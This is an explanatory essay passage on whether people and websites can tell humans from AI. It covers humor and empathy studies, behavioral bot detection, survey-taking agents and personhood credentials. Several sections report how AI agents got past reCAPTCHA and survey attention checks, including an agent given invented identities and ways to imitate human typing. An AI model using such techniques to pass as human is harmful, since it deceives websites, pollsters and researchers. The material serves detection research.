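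GPTZero's 89 percent success rate overstates how well it would work for a website. In that test, it chose between two conversations, exactly one of which involved a machine. A website would need to judge conversations one at a time, and GPTZero's accuracy at that was 77 percent. The judges were also newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar output during training.

### One word to prove you are human

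People have firm ideas about what a machine could not say. In 2018 the psychologists John McCoy and Tomer Ullman published a "minimal Turing test". They asked participants to imagine standing before a judge alongside an intelligent machine, with only one word to prove that they were the human. Participants chose "love" most often. Other participants then saw pairs of these words and decided which came from a human, and they found "poop" the most convincing.

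"Love" is an obvious choice for a person who believes machines lack feeling, but it is also an obvious choice for a machine trying to pass as human. A childish joke works better because people expect machines to be dignified. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators reasoned the same way when they decided that ELIZA was too rude to be an AI. A program can print either word, so the experiment measured what people believe about machines and gave the judge no real evidence about who had answered.

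### Are machines funny?

Audiences already liked machine-written jokes in 2024, although a whole joke is harder to write than a single word and humor had long seemed like something only people could do. In a University of Southern California study, which Gersema (2024) described in *Think you're funny?*, participants compared jokes by ChatGPT with jokes by ordinary people. Nearly 70 percent rated ChatGPT's as funnier and 25 percent preferred the human ones, according to Flip the Media's *Study finds AI-generated jokes funnier than human-created jokes University of Southern California*. A website that admitted visitors based on how funny they were would therefore have favored ChatGPT over ordinary people.

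In *Can AI Make Us Laugh?*, Toplyn and Amir (2025) compared jokes from Witscript, an AI joke generator that Toplyn developed, with those of a professional comedy writer, a harder standard to meet than most people's humor. The AI's jokes got as much laughter from a live audience as the professional's.

The best human jokes may still be better than the best machine ones. A 2025 study compared 335 memes captioned by people working alone, 307 by people with a chatbot's help and 150 by GPT-4o. Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* reports that 98 other people then rated them. GPT-4o's memes were funnier on average, but people working alone produced the funniest ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI generates memes funnier on average, but humans are funniest*. That advantage is little help in checking whether ordinary users are human, because their jokes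 are nearer the average.

Designers of joke generators can also discard the weaker attempts. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a system that writes many candidate jokes and uses a model of the audience's taste to select one. The system came first in English and Chinese in a contest among AI systems, in which people judged the jokes by comparing them in pairs. According to the paper, one reason humor studies disagree is that results depend heavily on who the raters are, their culture and how the researchers ask them.

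People have trouble telling whether a person or an AI wrote a joke, even when the joke is not especially good. In *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor* (Joshi, 2025), 174 participants rated AI and human jokes about equally and struggled to identify the AI ones. They liked the AI jokes more when they did not know the source. A study of comic insults in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)* (2026) also found no significant difference between ratings of AI and human work. The AI model imitated human comedians by repeatedly reusing certain phrases, but people and detection software still did poorly at identifying the author.

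A program can get a laugh without understanding the joke, by following patterns that worked before. Models have done less well on tests of understanding, such as recognizing a pun or telling a good joke from a bad one. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) examined oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. The models' ratings of human answers agreed only weakly with people's. People consistently found answers unrelated to the prompt unfunny, but the models still gave them credit for relevance and humor.

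This weakness doesn't help much in deciding whether an account belongs to a person. Someone who asks a stranger online for a joke sees only the joke, and people disagree enough about what is funny that an odd opinion is weak evidence of a machine.

### Looking for the wrong signs

People make fairly consistent mistakes about AI text. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and two colleagues reported six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to tell whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions like those on dating, job and home-rental sites. Participants did little better than chance. They tended to think a human had written text that used "I", contractions or stories about family, but none of these was a reliable sign of a human author. The researchers showed that an AI could exploit these expectations to produce text that readers found more human than text written by people.

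Finnish judges made the same mistake in 2026. In 23 rounds they cited colloquial language as evidence that an answer came from a person, and they were right in only two. One judge took an answer by ChatGPT for a person's because it was missing a comma and used a Finnish equivalent of "gonna". The judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal history or tested known limitations of AI models, but half of them began by looking at the language.

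GPT-5's written answers still contain clues that distinguish them from human ones, but people have trouble using those clues. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the performance of 3,824 human judges with that of a simple statistical program. The judges read pairs of answers, one human and one AI, to questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. On a standard scale where zero means guessing, their ability to pick out the human answer fell from 1.10 when the other was by GPT-4 to 0.27 when it was by GPT-5. The program, which used features such as length, punctuation and typos, still separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 98.3 percent for GPT-4's.

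GPT-4's answers had been recognizable mainly because they were too long. GPT-5's were closer to human length, and the best remaining clues were denser punctuation and a lack of typos, but people paid only modest attention to these. Asking people to find the machine's answer instead of the human's raised their score against GPT-5 to 0.77, still well below their 1.36 against GPT-4.

Teaching people to look for typos as a sign of a human writer would not help for long, because a machine can add them. In *A moral Turing test*, researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite another model's answers to be shorter and to include typos, and a new group of 77 participants found the rewritten answers harder to identify as machine-written.

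Suspicion also harms human writers. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* tested whether Japanese readers could tell human texts from AI texts. They did best on those by Claude 3.5, which 56.8 percent correctly attributed to a machine. Only 31.5 percent recognized the human-written text as human. A forum that removed every post its readers took for AI writing would also remove posts by many of its human members.

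## Does displayed emotion show that a person is there?

Displayed emotion does not show that a person is there, at least in text. Readers have rated AI-written sympathy as more compassionate than replies from trained crisis-line volunteers, and AI models outscore people on standard tests of emotional intelligence. People care whether someone feels the emotion in a message, but they can't tell from the message itself.

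### The empathy test in *Blade Runner*

In his 1968 novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Philip K. Dick clearly expresses the old idea that machines lack feeling. The hero, Rick Deckard, hunts escaped androids that look and talk like people, and he identifies them with an empathy test. According to Jones (2018) in *Lessons on robots from the book that inspired Blade Runner*, the novel's premise is that empathy defines what is human.

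In the 1982 film *Blade Runner*, the examiner asks questions meant to provoke emotions that androids supposedly cannot have. He then watches for physical responses such as pupil movement and reaction time, as Nautilus' *The Science Behind Blade Runner's Voight-Kampff Test* explains. These responses are hard to control, and he measures them with his own instrument in the same room. Online, someone judging emotion usually has no such instrument and must rely on how moving the words are, even though machines have become very good at writing moving text.

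### Who sounds more compassionate?

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants that compared AI with people who are good at expressing sympathy. The experiments used ten short first-person accounts, half happy and half painful. For each account, participants read one reply by a person and one by GPT-4, and rated how compassionate each was on a five-point scale.

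The first experiment compared GPT-4's replies with those of the five most compassionate of ten human writers. GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the people 3.50. In the third experiment, the human writers were five trained volunteers from crisis lines in Toronto, and the gap was slightly wider, at 4.08 to 3.47. Participants who did not know who wrote each reply preferred the AI's 74 percent of the time. GPT-4's lead was larger for painful experiences than for happy ones.

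The comparison has limits. The volunteers normally help people by telephone, but here they wrote to an invented stranger. The participants were also bystanders, who may judge a reply differently from someone in distress.

Studies of medical advice have mostly found AI's answers more empathetic than physicians'. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review, covers eight studies that measured empathy, and only one found no significant difference between AI and physicians. In a 2023 study of 195 questions from an online forum, clinicians who did not know who had written each answer rated 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of physicians' answers. In another study, 64 patients gave ChatGPT an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians 2.70. Physicians' limited time probably explains some of the difference.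 As Ovsyannikova and colleagues note, ChatGPT's answers in the forum study were much longer, and a busy doctor may not stop to console a stranger.

Most of this evidence concerns writing. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) pools studies of empathy in patient care, and the only one that gave patients an audio version had its raters judge just the transcript. The spoken Turing test described earlier suggests that people may still detect machines more often by voice than by writing, but this may not last. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that software already recognizes emotion in video and audio about as accurately as people do. A developer can use such software to grade a synthetic voice or face and keep adjusting it until the emotion seems right.

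### Tests of emotional intelligence

Machines may be able to produce a kind phrase without understanding what a person is going through. Schlegel and colleagues tested that understanding by giving six AI models five multiple-choice tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the test-taker must choose what an employee most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores used for comparison come from the studies that first validated the tests.

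| What the test measures | Six AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best response to a distressing situation | 78% | 52% |
| Inferring an emotion or its cause | 78% | 60% |
| Recognizing blends of two emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

On the five tests, the models averaged 81 percent and the people 56 percent. Schlegel and colleagues tested the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in December 2024 and January 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The human samples were small and made up largely of students. Some of the questions are online, so they may have been in the models' training data. But Schlegel and colleagues then had GPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found them about as difficult overall as the originals, which would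 be hard to explain if the model had only memorized answers.

The tests measure knowledge about emotions, and a test-taker who feels no relief can still know that the employee would. They would also be a poor way to screen out AI, because a website that required a score of 70 percent would admit all six models and probably turn away most people.

### The same words with a different label

People tend to value a sympathetic reply less when they think an AI wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies. AI wrote all the replies, but some participants were told that a person had, so any difference came from what they believed. Those who believed a person had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after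 reading it. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and less for those that mainly showed understanding.

Labeling replies as AI-written does not always remove the AI's advantage. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues told participants who had written each reply, the AI's lead over the crisis volunteers fell from 0.83 to 0.38 points.

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found a weaker effect. They used advice to a friend facing a breakup, choosing the 50 texts by people and the 50 by GPT-4 that earlier readers had thought most human. GPT-4's 50 averaged 4.40 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely human-written". In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the AI's advice scored higher for quality, and labeling advice as human or AI made no significant difference. But participants may not have noticed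 the label, because the researchers had to exclude 288 of the original 931 for misremembering their instructions. In a second experiment, with 500 participants, the label and a matching icon appeared on every page. Advice labeled as human scored 3.91 for quality, and advice labeled as AI scored 3.60. The AI label also lowered ratings of whether the author seemed to share the friend's emotions.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile given who was judging. Festor and colleagues' participants assessed advice for someone else, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants had described something from their own lives. People probably care more about who is offering sympathy when they are the ones receiving it.

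*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes four studies in which participants chose between a human and an AI, knowing which was which, and received replies from the one they chose. They picked the human 57 to 62 percent of the time, but in all four studies they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic. The difference in ratings was small in the most realistic study, in which 148 people described events from their own lives and received replies written for them.

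Changing the label on a message from human to AI makes a difference because people care about more than the words. Suppose a woman whose father has died receives a kind note and then learns that a program sent it automatically. The wording is the same, but she no longer has any reason to think that somebody was thinking of her. Much of the note's value depended on that, and the note could not prove it. For the same reason, someone who uses AI to win a stranger's trust has a motive to hide it.

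Suspicion can also reduce the value of messages that people really write. In studies by Rubin and colleagues, some participants suspected without prompting that a supposedly human author had used AI, and they found the reply less empathic. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns in *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (British Friends of the Hebrew University) that messages may stop seeming sincere as people begin to assume that AI writes all of them.

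### From expression to feeling

The case against using emotion as a test for humans has three steps:

1. A judge at a distance observes only expression, such as words, sounds and images.
2. Software can learn to produce convincing expression from examples, whether or not it feels anything.
3. Convincing expression therefore cannot establish that the sender feels anything.

The second step used to be the doubtful one, but it now has good evidence. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) divides sympathetic writing into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing the other person, reassuring them that their feelings are normal, and giving advice. The study examined replies to people who had asked for support on Reddit. AI replies usually began by alternating paraphrase and reassurance, then moved on to advice and information. A longer version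 of this template fit 83 to 90 percent of AI replies in the first sample and 60 to 83 percent in a second. Readers rated three AI models 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy, and rated human writers with a background in psychology 3.71. A writer can follow this template without feeling anything, as a tired call-center worker does when reading sympathetic lines from a script.

Displayed emotion can be evidence of a person even if it is not proof, but only if people show it more often than machines do. It was useful evidence when few programs could respond sensibly to grief. Suppose a website received 1,000 answers from physicians and 1,000 from ChatGPT. At the rates found in the 2023 forum study, about 46 of the physicians' answers and 451 of ChatGPT's would seem empathetic. A visitor who took an empathetic answer as a sign of a human author would be wrong about 91 percent of the time.

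A judge could instead treat sympathy that follows the AI template as a sign of a machine. The short opening pattern fit 88 to 92 percent of AI replies in the first sample, but it also fit 61 percent of human ones, so a website that blocked it would block most of the human writers. Personal experience looks like a better clue, but a test that required it would still fail most of the hired writers. In the first sample, 17 percent of them mentioned any, while no replies from the three models did. In the second sample, 68 percent of Reddit commenters mentioned some. An impostor can also tell a model to invent a past, as the persona prompts in the Turing tests did.

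The argument holds whether or not AI systems have feelings. If a future system did feel grief, it would pass a perfect test for grief without being human, and a person who felt no grief would fail. So even if a website could detect feelings directly, it could not use them to determine which accounts belong to people.

### Are long relationships harder to fake?

A single kind message is easy to produce, but a relationship involves months of attention, some sacrifice and a shared past. It seems reasonable to expect that a machine could not sustain one.

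Time alone is not much of an obstacle for AI, because software does not get tired or lose interest. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai have tens of millions of monthly users. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, the researchers asked 981 people to talk with an AI for five minutes a day. Participants became more inclined to discuss personal matters with AI and less inclined to discuss them with people, but only when the conversations turned personal.

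These participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the study does not show that a machine can pose as a person for a month. They also spent only about two hours and twenty minutes in conversation, far less than a friendship involves. But repeated contact made people more willing to confide in a machine, and there was no sign that they tired of its sympathy.

Knowing the source still affected how people experienced the support. In two other experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to talk about an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in the future, even if they had originally asked for a person.

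Sacrifice might be more convincing, as when a friend gives up an evening to write a careful letter. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies did feel more cared for when they thought a reply had taken effort. But they believed that the AI had put in more effort than the people, even though they knew which replies it had written. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were human. Readers can judge effort only from the finished text, and a program can produce a long, attentive letter in seconds. Visiting a friend in the hospital is much harder to fake, but it is not an online display of emotion.

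A shared past can be good evidence between people who already know each other. One friend can ask the other about something that happened on a walk and that neither ever wrote down. A program without access to either friend's memory would have to guess. This test shows that someone is the same person as before, so it doesn't help a website check a new visitor. It also fails when the whole relationship has taken place online, because the program can keep a record of everything the two have shared.

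### People who seem unfeeling

In Dick's novel, a police inspector warns Deckard that a small group of psychiatric patients with flattened emotions might fail the empathy test. The police would take them for androids and discover the mistake only after killing them. Real tests of displayed emotion carry a milder version of this risk, because people who show less emotion don't necessarily feel less. Depression and Parkinson's disease can make a face less expressive, some autistic people speak in an unusually even tone, and someone writing in a second language may stick to plain, stock phrases.

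Observers often react more to the style of expression than to its content. In 2017, the psychologist Noah Sasson and colleagues found that observers formed less favorable first impressions of autistic people than of others after briefly seeing or hearing them. The difference disappeared when observers read only a transcript of the same speech. The observers were judging qualities such as likability, not whether someone was a machine, but a test that relied on voice or facial expression would invite the same bias.

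A test of whether people understand human feelings could also exclude some humans. Epstein, Bordyug and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the search for the perfect blade runner*, gave 42,063 internet volunteers 66 multiple-choice questions about distinctively human traits, including emotions, relationships and communication. Many did surprisingly badly, and people who chose "other" for their gender or sexual orientation were among those who tended to score lower. The researchers wanted to find good judges of humanness, not to decide who counts as human. But a website that used such questions to admit visitors would reject many people, especially those from already marginalized groups.

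People without any unusual affect are also mistaken for machines, as often happened when readers judged the Turing test transcripts described earlier. Software has made similar errors, especially with second-language writers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors attributed 61 percent of the essays to AI, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. These early detectors tended to treat predictable wording as a sign of a machine, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices sound more like a native speaker's, the share attributed to AI fell to 12 percent.

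## Could a better test of behavior last?

A better behavioral test could work for a while, but probably not permanently. In 2026 researchers could still tell most AI agents from people by how they type, move around a page and make mistakes. But anyone can train an imitator on recordings of people doing these things, so such a test lasts only while imitation costs more money than it brings in.

### Checks that ask nothing

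Google launched reCAPTCHA v3 in 2018 to judge visitors without interrupting them. It is a passive check, which means it collects data in the background while someone uses a page. Such checks can record mouse paths, typing rhythm, cookies, browsing history, the network address, and device details such as fonts and screen size. reCAPTCHA v3 turns its data into a score, and the website decides how low a score to accept.

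A machine can score well without moving like a person. Roundtable, which sells a competing check, tested reCAPTCHA v3 on Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* reports that Operator got a high "human" score even though it clicked the exact center of each button and pasted its text. In *Guilty until proven human*, Roundtable co-founder Agrawal argues that such products mostly score the reputation of the browser and network and hardly consider behavior.

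Researchers with no such product to sell also got agents past these checks. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six AI agents to websites with various defenses. Two, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defense when running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three older automation tools with no AI also passed reCAPTCHA v3. Agents with a "stealth" mode often did worse, because their disguises produced odd browser settings or their traffic came from blacklisted addresses. The good reputation of the researchers' university network may have helped the tools they ran locally.

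The same kinds of data can reveal much more than these products detected. Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish all six agents from people by combining network and browser details. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) concentrated on behavior. They had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post to a forum on a mock website. Some agents pasted whole passages, while others typed with gaps of less than 10 milliseconds between keys. People typed more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movements made almost no errors and detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one.

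But nobody had told these agents to hide, and the classifier had been trained on earlier sessions by the same seven agents. A new agent, or an old one with a better typing routine, would be harder to catch. Claude, for example, normally filled in text fields instantly, but it typed one key at a time when instructed to.

### Testing for human limits

A CAPTCHA depends on something people do better than machines, and few such things remain. A test could instead look for things people cannot help doing badly. In the Stroop task, a person sees a color word and must name the color of its letters. People take longer to answer "green" when the green letters spell "BLUE", because they read the word automatically. They also tend to slow down after a mistake. In *Proof of Human as a research agenda, not a product feature*, Agrawal adds that attention declines and errors cluster as people tire. Quick,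 steady answers throughout would therefore suggest a machine.

Roundtable's product applies this idea by trying to infer the same traits from ordinary typing and mouse movements, since websites cannot ask every visitor to take part in a psychology experiment. The company concedes that a programmer can easily write a bot that fakes the Stroop delay, but argues that imitating all of human cognition is much harder.

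The company's founders are among the researchers behind the most detailed test of the idea, *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), which gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and three AI models. On 13 tasks the models performed about as well as people, so results alone did little to distinguish them. A classifier that examined how participants reached those results did much better, with an average AUC of 0.88. AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen machine, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

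Evidence from outside the company supports this. Schug and Lake (2026), in *Are they human?*, used the limits of working memory to distinguish people from AI models. Their task, which involved recalling items in order, worked even when the models had instructions to imitate human memory. *Just Be Human* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.993 for a set of questions that reveal common biases in human judgment, and 0.983 against a survey-taking program designed to impersonate people.

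Some human limits are easier to imitate than others. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four AI models attempt ten psychology experiments in a web browser. Many sessions never finished, but in those that did, the models reproduced some typical human patterns reliably and others not at all. A test must therefore use the patterns that models fail to reproduce, and these may change with each new model.

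Reaction times may not remain a reliable test either. *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment with 39 participants, several of whom the researchers suspected were bots. The suspected bots' reaction times tended to form a bell curve, without the tail of slow responses that people produce, and a slow answer did not make the next one more likely to be slow. Nobody confirmed that these participants were bots. The researchers expect future bots to copy the human patterns too.

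### An AI that takes surveys

Online surveys have long used behavioral tests called attention checks to catch bots and careless people. The political scientist Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed nearly all of them, and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in *PNAS*. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini and a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey it received an invented identity, including age, education and income, and it remembered its earlier answers. When posing as an 88-year-old with grown children, it reported spending no time at children's sports events.

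Westwood gave the agent 20 standard attention checks 300 times each. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. Some researchers instead set tasks that are easy for AI and nearly impossible for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. The agent declined to attempt 97.7 percent of these. Using the agent to complete a survey cost about 5 cents, while a typical survey paid $1.50.

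The 99.8 percent pass rate covers only the agent's answers, so it does not show whether the agent could pass a check on how it typed. Westwood had also written software to simulate mouse movements, reading time and typing errors, but left it out of the bulk runs to save time.

In *Reply to Westwood*, the survey researchers Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued that Westwood had overstated the danger, because completing one survey is much easier than going undetected on a managed platform, where the company tracks accounts and devices over many surveys. One of them works for such a platform, Prolific, and another used to advise it. A study that Prolific funded flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI-written, but about 16 percent of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey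 data?*. Westwood replied that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detector.

Surveys that anyone can open from a link are more exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

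The best evidence on both sides of this dispute comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026). They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents but few people. The most effective test was based on typing. Others used instructions in transparent text, which people cannot see but agents read. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five tests.

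| Who took the survey | Flagged as possible AI |
|---|---|
| People, in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific accounts | 6.0% |
| Mechanical Turk accounts | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents working alone | 100% |
| Agents by experts who did not know the tests | 100% |
| Agent by an expert who knew the tests | 0% |

The expert who knew the tests did not try to evade reCAPTCHA v3, so the last result covers only the other four. Commercial agents working alone still failed when given an improved version of Westwood's prompt. The 41 percent may include people who pasted text or looked up answers, so it is not a count of bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman reports that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who took surveys for money.

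### Whatever can be recorded can be copied

The general argument against a lasting behavioral test is that a website receives only a record of keys, clicks and times, which a machine can learn to imitate. A test's designer collects such records from people and finds patterns that machines lack. An attacker can also collect them, by paying volunteers or recording visitors to another site, and then train a model to produce the same patterns. If the attacker can try the test repeatedly, they can use the results to find what still needs fixing. To imitate fatigue, for example, the machine only has to send the data that a tired person would.

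Rmus and colleagues tested part of this argument with Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human decisions. On three tasks, a classifier judged Centaur human in 44 percent of runs, compared with at most 20 percent for ordinary AI models. Rmus and colleagues then trained models to match the patterns that the classifier measured. These models differed from people by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for Centaur and more than 1 for the ordinary models.

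The trained models lost most of their improvement on a different task, where the difference was 0.66. A designer who keeps changing the tasks can therefore stay ahead of attackers for a time. But the designer must record people doing each new task before using it to judge anyone, and an attacker can start making recordings as soon as the task is in use.

### Making imitation unprofitable

Agrawal accepts that a capable model will eventually be able to imitate human typing. He gives the best reply to the argument: "Defense doesn't need to be permanent; it needs to be economical." Suppose an imitator costs *F* to build and *c* per attempt to run, a share *p* of attempts succeed, and each success is worth *v*. An attacker who makes *n* attempts profits only if *n*(*pv* − *c*) is greater than *F*. If *pv* is less than *c*, every attempt adds to the loss.

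The agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, and it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people. Westwood's agent cost 5 cents to complete a survey that paid $1.50, so it would cover its running costs by passing one survey in 30. Much of the difference in cost probably comes from getting past tests of typing and hidden text, which Westwood's bulk runs did not face.

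The economic reply works best when each pass is worth little, the cost recurs with every attempt, and attackers cannot study the test in advance. Every agent whose designer did not know Zhang and colleagues' tests failed them, so secrecy matters a good deal. The reply is much weaker when the attacker wants something other than the fee. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in any of seven national polls in the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost only $324, although the attacker would also need accounts that the pollster happened to select.

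Costs can also fall quickly. If the cost of running the undetected agent dropped tenfold, to 62 cents, the agent would make money on a $1 survey. If someone released an imitator for free, others wouldn't have to pay to build one, just as free software removed that cost for picture puzzles. If imitation stayed expensive, attackers could still hire people, who already have human limits.

### One percent of 100 million users

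Even a test that machines cannot beat may reject too many people. If a service has 100 million human users and its check wrongly rejects 1 percent of them, it locks out one million people. At the 2.4 percent rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, it would lock out 2.4 million. If the service also had one million bots and the check caught 95 percent of them, then at the 1 percent error rate it would block 950,000 bots and one million people, so just over half of the accounts it blocked would belong to people.

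Rejecting fewer people lets more machines in. If the scores of people and machines form bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 0.88 that is set to reject 1 percent of people will catch about a quarter of the machines. One with an AUC of 0.993 will catch about 87 percent.

Screening can discard good data in practice too. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) compared three screening methods on a November 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 people. One kept only people whose names and addresses matched voter records. It removed 64 percent of respondents and slightly increased error, because most of those removed were genuine, including people who didn't want to give their address.

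These errors are likely to affect the same people repeatedly. Someone who dictates text, navigates with a screen reader or has a tremor may produce an unusual record on every visit. Visitors who fail a puzzle can at least see what they got wrong, but those who fail a passive check may get no explanation and have nothing to correct.

### When the bot is somebody's assistant

Suppose a woman with severe arthritis asks an AI agent to buy her a concert ticket, while a scalper uses the same agent to buy hundreds. The agent types and moves the mouse the same way for both. A perfect detector would identify the agent as a machine both times, and a website that blocked both purchases would turn away a genuine customer. If the website allowed both, the detector would not have stopped the scalper.

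Fayolle and colleagues point out that a website may want to block programs that collect its text for AI training but admit agents that act for its customers. Some agents can now identify themselves through Web Bot Auth, a system for attaching cryptographic signatures to their requests. Wang and colleagues note that this is voluntary, so a scalper can leave the signature off. A signature also doesn't show whether one person is behind a hundred agents. An agent could carry proof of personhood from its user, but the website would have to trust that the user had not lent that proof to someone else.

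## How does a personhood credential work?

Before giving out a personhood credential, an issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. The holder can then prove to any website that they are on the issuer's list, without showing which entry is theirs. This proof depends on a secret number stored on the holder's phone, so recordings of how thousands of people type and click do not help a machine produce it.

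### The 2024 proposal

Adler and colleagues published the proposal in August 2024. According to MIT Media Lab's *How “personhood credentials” could help prove you’re a human online*, the group included 32 researchers from institutions including OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT and Harvard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that first developed World, which enrolls people by scanning their irises. An employee of that company advised the researchers. The researchers disclose both facts in the paper and endorse no particular system. They disagreed about whether issuers should rely on government documents, vouching or biometrics, and whether an issuer should serve the whole world or a single region.

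They did agree on two requirements:

- Credential limit: an issuer gives each person at most one credential and takes steps against theft and transfer, such as making credentials expire.
- Unlinkable pseudonymity: the holder has a separate pseudonym at each service. Nobody can trace the holder from one service to another, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

A website could easily enforce one account per person by demanding a national ID number, or protect privacy by giving an account to anyone who asks. Doing both at once requires cryptography, which researchers have been developing for anonymous credentials since the 1980s.

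### From a secret to a proof

The simplest design uses a hash function, H, which turns any input into a short string that looks random. The same input always gives the same output, but nobody can feasibly work back from the output to a long random input.

1. The holder's phone picks a long random number *s* and keeps it secret.
2. The phone computes a commitment, *C* = H(*s*), and sends it to the issuer. The issuer checks the person and adds *C* to a public list, without ever learning *s*.
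3. When the holder visits a service, the phone computes a nullifier, *N* = H(*s*, service), from the secret and the service's name.
4. The phone sends *N* along with a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know a number *s* such that H(*s*) is on the issuer's list and H(*s*, service) is *N*."
5. The service checks the proof and looks for *N* in its records. If *N* is new, the service stores it and opens an account.

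The proof has to cover the commitment and the nullifier together. Otherwise, a holder could prove they were on the list and then invent a new nullifier for every account.

In 1989, the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a simple way to prove that you know a number without revealing anything about it. Suppose the secret number is 7. The holder publishes 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23. All the powers below are also remainders after division by 23.

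To prove they know the secret, the holder picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴, which is 16. The service replies with a random challenge, say 3. The holder computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends 3, because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps and 25 is 3 more than 22. The service checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ and accepts the proof because both come to 8.

An impostor could prepare for one challenge, but anyone able to answer two different challenges after sending the same 16 could calculate the secret from the two answers. The service learns nothing about the secret from the exchange, because it could have produced an equally convincing record on its own by choosing the challenge and answer first and then finding an opening number to fit. Anyone can find the 7 in this example by trying all 11 possibilities, but real systems use numbers far too large for this to work.

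A personhood credential needs a more elaborate proof, because showing *C* itself would identify the holder. The issuer can hash the commitments in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one value remains. In a list of about a million, a path of 20 hashes connects each commitment to that final value. The phone proves that it has such a path without revealing it, so the service learns only that the visitor is one of about a million people. If only five people have enrolled, the proof offers little privacy.

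Many designs use a signature instead of the public list. The issuer signs the commitment, and the holder proves they have a valid signature without showing it.

### Joining two forums

Suppose Lena enrolls with an issuer and then joins a gardening forum and a political forum. Her phone computes a different nullifier for each forum, shortened here to four characters.

| Party | What it holds |
|---|---|
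| Issuer | Lena's name, a note that she has enrolled, and everyone's commitments |
| Gardening forum | Nullifier a41c and what she posts there |
| Political forum | Nullifier 09e7 and what she posts there |

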